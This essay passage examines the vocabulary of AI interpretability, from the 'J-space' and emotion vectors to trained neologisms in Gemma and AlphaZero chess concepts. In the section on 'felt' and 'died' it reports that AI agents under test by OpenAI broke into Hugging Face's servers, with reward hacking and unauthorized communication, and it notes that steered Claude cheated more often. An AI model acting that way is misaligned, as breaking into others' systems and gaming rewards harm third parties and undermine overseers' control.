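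Gurnee and colleagues built a tool called the Jacobian lens to look for something similar in a language model. A Jacobian is a table showing how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. The lens averages the effect of the activations on later output over many contexts to find the concepts that the model is "poised to verbalize" (*Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, 2026). Suppose that raising one activation by 0.1 raises the score of the word "bridge" by 0.5 in one text, 0.3 in another and 0.1 in a third. The average increase is 0.3, or 3 points per unit of activation. This activation would then count in favour of "bridge" even in a text where the model never writes the word.

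Gurnee and colleagues call the patterns they found this way the J-space, after the Jacobian. *Mind the J-Space* reports their claims that the representations in it are reportable and steerable, that the model uses them for reasoning, that much of the rest of the network can read them, and that they matter more for demanding tasks than for routine ones. The essay notes that these claims are narrower than the claim that Claude is conscious.

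"J-space" is almost as meaningless as G0034, so the researchers have already partly carried out McDermott's test. One can state all five properties using only that name. "Global workspace" adds the idea that the network is organized like the brain in this respect. That idea is useful if it leads researchers to check whether the network has other features of the brain's workspace. Because the term comes from a scientific theory, it is clearer which features to check than it is with "emotion."

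The term "global workspace" also brings in consciousness, because the theory it comes from was meant to explain why people are conscious of some things and not others. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, begins with brain activity that scientists call "consciously accessible". It says that when a pattern in the J-space is active, the model has the corresponding word "on its mind". For most readers, having something on one's mind means consciously thinking about it. An activation that makes a word more likely later does not show that the model is consciously thinking about that word.

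Dehaene and Naccache (2026) commented on the paper at Anthropic's invitation in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* Few people are better placed to judge whether the term fits. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* presents their commentary as one of several independent perspectives, and also says that their model of the brain inspired much of the work. They discussed the findings with one of the researchers while the paper was still changing, partly in response to their questions. This probably improved the paper, but it makes them less like outside referees. Even if everyone agreed that the model has a workspace, the question in their title of whether it is conscious would remain. The theory is about brains, and someone could accept it while doubting that the same organization would make a computer program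 conscious.

### Concepts learned from human writing

Human categories may fit language models better than they fit most other things, because these networks learn by predicting text that people wrote. A frustrated customer writes differently from a satisfied one, so a model that can tell them apart will better predict their next words. Further training teaches the model to write as a particular character, the helpful assistant, and Sofroniew and colleagues compare the model to an author writing about someone in a novel. If the concept of desperation helps the model predict what a desperate character will do, the same concept may affect what it writes for the assistant. Sofroniew and colleagues also found broadly similar activity in the emotion vectors before and after this further training, which suggests that most of the structure came from human text.

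Language models learn from text in which people have used the concepts of belief, fear and desire in billions of sentences. Even if Churchland were right that folk psychology is a false theory of people, learning it would still help a network predict what people write. The case of phlogiston is different, because chemists applied that concept to burning wood, which their ideas had not shaped.

But this only supports the claim that the model represents the concepts. A model trained on eighteenth-century chemistry books would need a concept of phlogiston to predict them well, and its internal states might include a "phlogiston" vector. That vector would not be evidence that the computer contained phlogiston. Claude presumably also has concepts of hunger and tiredness, and these are not evidence that it gets hungry or tired. An earlier version, Claude Sonnet 3.7, once claimed to be wearing a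 blue blazer, which it could do because people write about blazers.

The concept of desperation, unlike that of phlogiston, can affect the behaviour of the character the model is playing. This brings the model closer to having a state that works like the emotion. How close depends on what the model does with the concept, which human writing doesn't settle. A network can do a familiar task in an unfamiliar way, as the one that learned modular addition did. The "panicked" vector, for example, became active when a document said there were 20 customers and the model had counted 21. No one knows whether this is a mild form of what stories about panic describe or a different state, useful for checking sums, that happens to lie in a similar direction. Since Sofroniew and colleagues began with 171 human words, they were unlikely to find a state for which people have no word.

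Sceptics draw the opposite conclusion from the same training. *Microsoft AI chief warns against teaching AI systems to act humanlike* (Metz, 2026) reports their view that models claim to feel emotions simply because they learned from language that describes machines in human terms. The philosopher Colin Allen told Metz that there is probably a fundamental limit to how humanlike these systems can become without a nervous system or the biochemistry that accompanies human emotion. Stanford's Luo Lab, which studies the brain, considers it debatable whether emotional computations in a language model can teach us about those in the brain. These points are stronger against a model's reports of its feelings than against the steering results, which don't rely on the model's descriptions of itself.

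### The dispute over "felt" and "died"

Researchers argued publicly about such words in the late summer of 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. On 29 August the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published an account of the incident in what he called plain English. He called groups of agents "civilizations" and wrote that agents became "giddy with excitement" and that many "died trying". The next day Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex who studies consciousness, called the account "dangerously misleading".

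*Why AI Isn’t Conscious* pairs some of Patel's phrases with Seth's answers. Patel suggested that an agent probably felt as if it had spent a week banging its head against a wall, and Seth replied that agents do not experience time or anything else. When Patel said that agents had died, Seth replied that they were never alive. Seth also denied that agents assume things, want things or figure things out.

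Seth's denials cover different kinds of words. "Giddy" implies a feeling, and nothing in a log of messages could establish one. "Died" suggests a permanent loss, although a stopped program can usually run again. "Assumed" and "figured out" are easier to defend. If an agent assumes a password is still valid, we can predict that it will try the password and, if that fails, do something else, whether or not the agent experiences anything. Someone could therefore agree with Seth about giddiness and death and still say the agents figured out how to get in.

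In *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, Olson (2026) says that Patel relied heavily on what the agents wrote, such as one agent's "Emotional check… gut says… sacrifice". Olson answers that this is no evidence that the agent felt an emotion or understood death, and she prefers OpenAI's explanation in terms of reward hacking, persistence and unauthorized communication. The emotion study also found that when steering made Claude more likely to cheat, its writing showed no sign of desperation, so an agent's wording can be a poor guide to its internal state. OpenAI's terms have human associations too, since we admire persistence in people, but they imply less about what goes on inside the agent.

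Hurley (2026), in *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI*, found that critics objected to the human words for different reasons. Some thought the words went beyond the evidence, some that they shifted blame away from the company, and some that they would lead the public to give AI systems a moral standing they have not earned. Only the first is a reason to think the words are false. An accurate description of an agent's goals could still distract people from asking why OpenAI had not contained it. Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, sided with Seth and thought Patel's post was a problem partly because it was well written and compelling.

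Defenders of human terms mostly said that these terms help people predict what agents will do. Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, warned of "*insufficient* anthropomorphism", because people who think of AI systems as tools will expect them to be more passive and less capable than they are. In *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, Goedecke (2026) argues that describing agents in human terms explains why they cooperated, divided into planners and workers, and sometimes refused to take part. He compares this to saying that Amazon "wants" something, which is useful although a company has no feelings. His argument is close to Dennett's view that a pattern is real if it supports good predictions.

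Goedecke's comparison with Amazon works because everyone knows that companies don't have feelings, so saying that Amazon is afraid of a competitor misleads nobody. Readers have no such shared knowledge about AI agents, and *Why AI Isn't Conscious* reports that Patel's account left its writer believing the agents were sentient. Explaining the agents' behavior in human terms is also easier after the event than before it. Human groups both cooperate and fall apart, so a person who expected agents to behave like people could have explained either outcome. To show that human terms improve predictions, someone would have to write down what those terms imply before the next test, then check whether that prediction fits the result better than one made without them.

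## New words for what networks compute

Critics of human terms for AI seldom say what should replace them. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025), from Google DeepMind, is an exception and makes the strongest case so far for new words. Its premise is that people and machines divide the world into different concepts. If that is right, interpretability is a communication problem, and it needs neologisms, new words for concepts that existing vocabulary does not express. Some would teach a model a human concept, such as what people mean by variety. Others would name one of the model's concepts so that people could learn it.

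There is some evidence that networks use categories unfamiliar to us, but these categories don't always need new words. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that recognize elephants by their hide rather than their shape, and others that identify a fish by the fingers of the angler holding it. Once researchers had noticed the fingers, they could describe the problem in ordinary English. The Othello network also divided up the board in an unexpected way, but "mine" and "yours" were enough to describe it.

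Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim concede that existing words may be able to describe any concept, but object that the description could be very long. Without the word "house", people would have to explain the idea every time, and they could not combine it into "houseboat" or "courthouse". This is a good reason to coin a word, but it shows only that new words are convenient, which is less than the paper's title claims.

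Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim also expect new words to keep researchers from seeing what they hope to see. In 2017 OpenAI reported a single neuron that tracked sentiment, or whether a text was positive or negative. The three researchers would write that neuron's concept as "sentiment" with a small M for "machine", as a reminder that it probably differs from the human concept in ways nobody has worked out. McDermott's label G0034 went further by dropping the familiar word altogether. The marked word is easier to remember than G0034 but keeps more of the old associations.

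### Training a word while the model stays fixed

A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers called its embedding, then computes everything else from these lists. To add a word, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim create a token that occurs in no existing text and give it a starting embedding, either random or copied from another word. They then write prompts that contain the new word, and pair each prompt with an answer they want and one they don't. Training changes only the new embedding to make the wanted answers more likely and the others less likely, so the model works exactly as before on prompts without the new word.

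Suppose that a toy model has to choose between a wanted and an unwanted answer, and that the new word has the embedding (a, b). The fixed part of the model computes 2a − b, which is the logarithm of how many times likelier the wanted answer is. Training goes as follows:

- At the start, the embedding is (0, 0), so 2a − b is 0 and the two answers are equally likely.
- The quickest way to increase 2a − b is to move the embedding in the direction (2, −1).
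- Half a step in that direction gives (1, −0.5), so 2a − b becomes 2.5.
- The wanted answer is now about 12 times as likely as the other, or 92 per cent against 8.

Training has not changed the numbers 2 and −1, which stand for the frozen model. It has only found an input that the model already responds to in the desired way. The method can therefore give people a way to elicit a behavior only if the model is already capable of it.

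In one experiment, researchers asked Google's language model Gemma to ensure that its answers were 400 to 600 words long, or 600 to 1,000. Gemma never kept within these limits on the test questions when the prompt used "ensure", but it kept within them much more often when a trained word replaced "ensure".

Another new word was meant to make answers more varied. Its training examples came from a larger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had to give a different answer each time it was given the same question. The researchers then had Gemma guess a secret number from 1 to 9. Guessing at random gives a 69 per cent chance (1 − (8/9)¹⁰) of finding the number within ten guesses. Without the new word, Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so even after 100 guesses its chance was only about 20 per cent, close to the 2 in 9 it would have if it never guessed anything else. Adding the new word to the prompt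 made its guesses much more varied, which increased its chance of success.

Both words stand for concepts that English can already express. The experiments show that Gemma responded badly to the English wording, but they don't show that people lacked the vocabulary to understand Gemma.

In a third experiment, which went in the other direction, Gemma scored several of its own answers to each question, and the researchers trained a new word to produce answers like the highest-scoring ones. When they asked for answers that were "extremely" good in this new sense, Gemma later scored them 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when they asked for answers that were "extremely not" good. So the word worked with "not", even though the training examples contained no negations. The difference in scores is small, partly because Gemma gives most answers a 4. The researchers also had to read the answers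 and describe them in English to find out which answers Gemma scores highly. The good ones were effusive, and the bad ones were often refusals.

### Models that describe their own new words

Asking the model what a new word means would be quicker. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tried this with a small version of Gemma in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. They trained new words for seven kinds of answer, using 2,100 examples for each, and then asked Gemma for synonyms and descriptions. For a word trained on wrong answers, Gemma's description included "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers", although the training had included no descriptions.

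Since a model might make up a definition, the researchers checked each one by putting it into the prompt in place of the new word. In an early trial, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for a word that stood for one-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, which is 65 per cent of the way to the training answers' average of 1.2. "Lack" also shortened the answers of another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose median fell from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym because no person would take it as a request for brevity.

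The main experiment measured all seven words in the same way:

| Intended effect | New word | Long description | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |

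Most of the long descriptions worked about as well as the new words. This is a success for the method, but it weakens the claim that existing vocabulary is inadequate, because the descriptions are in English. The concepts were also easy to express from the start, since the researchers had produced the training examples by asking a stronger model in plain English for short answers, flattering answers and so on.

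The descriptions may not be purely Gemma's account either. Gemini wrote them by summarizing Gemma's replies to twelve questions, and the prompts for these replies contained the new word. The descriptions could therefore reflect, for example, the flattering style of the replies rather than their statements about flattery. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues suspect that something similar happened with "like".

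Some of the synonyms may be left over from the word each embedding started as, rather than clues to what the new word came to mean. The embedding for short answers started as a copy of the embedding for "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms for it included "exact", "precise" and "accurate" itself. The embedding for flattery started as "single", and its synonyms included "unique" and "unrivaled". The starting words were not quite neutral, because simply asking for an "accurate" answer closed 27 per cent of the gap for short answers.

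Another new word comes closer to naming a concept that people lack. It stands for answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than it does to a reference answer, a property that is hard to put into words. When the prompt used this word, 67 per cent of Gemma's answers had the property, compared with 28 per cent when the prompt contained five examples instead. For the ordinary concept of a short answer, examples worked better, producing short answers 92 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for a new word. A trained word can therefore convey something that a few examples do not, but here it conveyed information about Gemini's probabilities to Gemma, and the experiment did not test whether people understood those probabilities any better afterwards.

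### Chess concepts taught without words

AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself, and became stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked inside AlphaZero for concepts that people lack and tried to teach them to four grandmasters. According to the study's 2023 preprint, the grandmasters were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave.

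AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations of the game. Schut and colleagues compared its activations along the continuation it preferred with those along worse ones. They searched for a direction that scores the preferred continuation at least as high as the worse ones at every step. Suppose the preferred continuation produces the activations (2, 1) and then (3, 1), and a worse one produces (1, 1) and then (1, 2). The direction (1, 0) passes because it gives the preferred continuation scores of 2 and 3 and the worse one scores of 1 and 1. The direction (0, 1) fails because at the second step it gives the preferred continuation 1 and the worse one 2. The method also favours directions that use few of the activations, on the assumption that a concept should contain nothing irrelevant.

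This produced many directions that were familiar or applied to only one position. To find the useful ones, the researchers collected positions that were good examples of each direction, trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on some of them, and tested it on the others. This eliminated 97.6 per cent of the directions. They then kept a direction only if they could reconstruct it better from AlphaZero's games than from human ones, which removed 27.1 per cent of the rest. "New" here means missing from a sample of human games as AlphaZero's own network processes them, so a player might already know a "new" idea that seldom comes up in such games.

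Each grandmaster first tried four puzzles on each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. No one told the grandmasters what the concepts were.

Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles (25 per cent) before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 (47 per cent) afterwards. All four improved, one from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12 and another only from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. Scores rose for eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

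Schut and colleagues regard this as a proof of concept, and admit that the players may just have learned to look for stranger moves. They had ruled out a similar explanation for the network by training it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped it less, but the study had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied random positions. The scores may also understate what the players learned because, according to the preprint, the players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments on the final puzzles and then chose a different one.

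Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim cite the study as evidence that a machine's concepts can be alien but still learnable. It supports that claim better than their proposal, because the players learned from examples rather than new words. Schut and colleagues suggest that a truly novel concept may need its own term, but they describe one of theirs as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board" and warn that any such label oversimplifies. In their example position, most players would capture with a rook to keep attacking the enemy king, but AlphaZero withdraws its queen to regroup on the other side of the board.

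AlphaZero's way of dividing up chess also overlaps with the human one. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that probes could accurately read many human chess concepts from its activations. A language model might get its human concepts from human text, but AlphaZero's training included no human games. Some concepts may be useful to any strong chess player, human or machine.

### What if people cannot understand the answer?

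Teaching people a machine's concepts makes sense only if people can understand them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call a general version of this assumption the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The principle is that people can understand the algorithms learned by networks that generalize, meaning networks that use patterns in their training data to deal with new cases. They present it as a conjecture and argue that without it researchers could not hope to explain networks by the causal steps inside them.

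They give some grounds for optimism. A network that generalizes has found regularities, and regularities allow a short description. For example, an equation and a starting position can replace a long record of a pendulum's positions. But they also note that a compressed computer file isn't easier to understand than the original. Even a short description of a network might therefore be one that nobody could follow.

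If the principle is false for some network, new words will not help, since people can't use a word for a concept they can't learn. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept a similar limit when they say a successful neologism has to name something only just beyond our present understanding. Researchers would have to treat a network whose concepts people can't learn as what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an oracle. They could believe its predictions only on external evidence, such as its past accuracy, which is weak evidence about situations unlike those people have tested it in.

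The principle could also fail in part. People might understand every step of a calculation but not millions of steps together, or a few experts might understand what nobody else can. The chess study can't show how common such partial failures are, because it selected concepts that another network could learn and taught them to some of the world's best players.

### Induction head, superposition and feature

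Interpretability researchers already have many technical terms of their own, some much more secure than others. "Induction head" is among the clearest. Suppose a text mentions Ada Quill and later contains "Ada" again. An induction head is an attention head that, at the second "Ada", retrieves what followed the first and makes the model more likely to predict "Quill". To find such heads, researchers give a model a string of random tokens followed by the same string again. They check which heads, at each token in the repeat, attend to the token that followed it the first time.

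This test doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of what a head is about, and it would work equally well if the heads were called G0052. Some researchers think that induction heads explain much of how models learn from examples in a prompt. They may be wrong, but the heads would still exist and meet the definition.

"Superposition" also has a mathematical definition, but it is still only a hypothesis about what networks do. Three features, for example, can share two dimensions if their directions are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are evenly spaced around a circle. Multiplying an activation by each direction in turn then gives these scores:

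| Active features | Activation | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| First only | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

If we ignore negative scores, we recover the right answer in the first case. In the second we can tell which features are active but not how strongly, and in the third we learn nothing. This is why superposition works only if few features are active at a time.

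*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, still uses the phrase "if superposition is real". It also points out that if two features always occur together, an autoencoder trained only to reconstruct activations can't reliably separate them without further assumptions. Another weakness of the hypothesis is that nobody can say whether a network has more features than dimensions without first defining what counts as one feature.

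"Feature" is the least secure of the three terms. Sharkey and colleagues list it as an open problem that current methods for breaking networks into parts lack solid theoretical foundations. They want to divide a network "at its joints", but attention heads are no better as units than single neurons, and some representations may extend over several layers. Each of an autoencoder's entries is an exact list of numbers, but readers infer its meaning mostly from the label a person gave it, such as "flattery".

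Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare features to subatomic particles, which physicists had to posit to explain what they could observe. They also stress that autoencoders depend on theory. Anyone who uses one assumes that features are directions and that only a few are active at once.

Features are posits, as phlogiston was, and there is evidence that they could be abandoned too. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same data from the same model and varied only their random starting values. With dictionaries of about 131,000 entries for the language model Llama 3 8B, the autoencoders shared only 30 per cent of their features. This inconsistency appeared in three language models, although one type of autoencoder was more consistent than another. The subtitle of *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*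 (2026) makes the related claim that "functional behavior does not guarantee feature reproducibility".

The disagreement between autoencoders suggests that they don't simply find the true parts of a network, but it doesn't prove that there are no true parts. Each autoencoder may find only some of them, just as two astronomers who each list a thousand real stars will produce different lists. If each dictionary held a random 131,000 of a network's features, a 30 per cent overlap would mean that the network had about 437,000 in total. The real figure could be very different, because some features are probably easier to find than others. If this explanation is right, larger dictionaries should agree more often, which researchers can check.

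Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder provides a useful way to divide up activations rather than a complete list of the features a model "truly" uses. If "feature" means one of the network's own basic parts, the word may therefore refer to nothing, as "phlogiston" did. Researchers can avoid this problem by using "feature" to mean only a direction they find useful, but then discovering a feature tells us much less about the network.

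### What a new vocabulary costs

Suppose researchers find a direction in a model's activations that no existing word fits, and they call it "vorn". A regulator asks whether the model is likely to deceive people, and they reply that its vorn is low. That doesn't answer the question until someone shows how vorn is related to deception. The researchers might show that when vorn is high, the model more often tells users things that its own internal states mark as false. But that explanation relies on "false" and on something close to "belief", so they would still have to explain how those concepts apply to a model, which may or may not be easier than explaining how "deception" does.

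People also tend to learn new words through old ones. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim imagine finding that a model's concept of a good answer matches the human one except for length. Schut and colleagues drew a graph connecting one of their chess concepts with familiar ones, such as space and the recapture of a piece. The chess puzzles show that examples can partly take the place of familiar words. But a grandmaster still used ordinary chess terms to explain why one of AlphaZero's moves was useful, saying for instance that it kept an enemy knight off an important square.

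This also happens outside AI. Johannsen had to explain "gene" in older words, and biologists later used it to state results that nobody could have stated before. The word was worth learning because it helped people predict how organisms inherit traits. Of the neologism and chess experiments, only the chess study measured whether people learned anything from a machine, and it used no new words. The neologism experiments mostly measured how reliably a word produces the intended behavior in a model. That matters for controlling the model, but it could improve without anyone understanding the model better.

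A new vocabulary would also have to stay small. Nobody could learn 34 million words, one for each entry in the autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim agree that a word can be too specific to be useful, such as a word for the exact position of the chairs around one table. Researchers would have to leave most entries as numbers in a file and choose which ones to name. Their choice would depend on what they already care about, so some of the bias that new words were meant to remove would return. Buzsáki's plan to build a vocabulary from brain mechanisms faces the same difficulty.

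Trained words also have a practical drawback, which is that an embedding is specific to one model. Another model's embeddings may be lists of a different length, and even if the lengths match, the same numbers won't generally have the same effect. When a company replaces its model, researchers have to train the word again, and they can't assume it still means the same thing. "Lack" did carry over from Gemma to Gemini, but it was already an English word.
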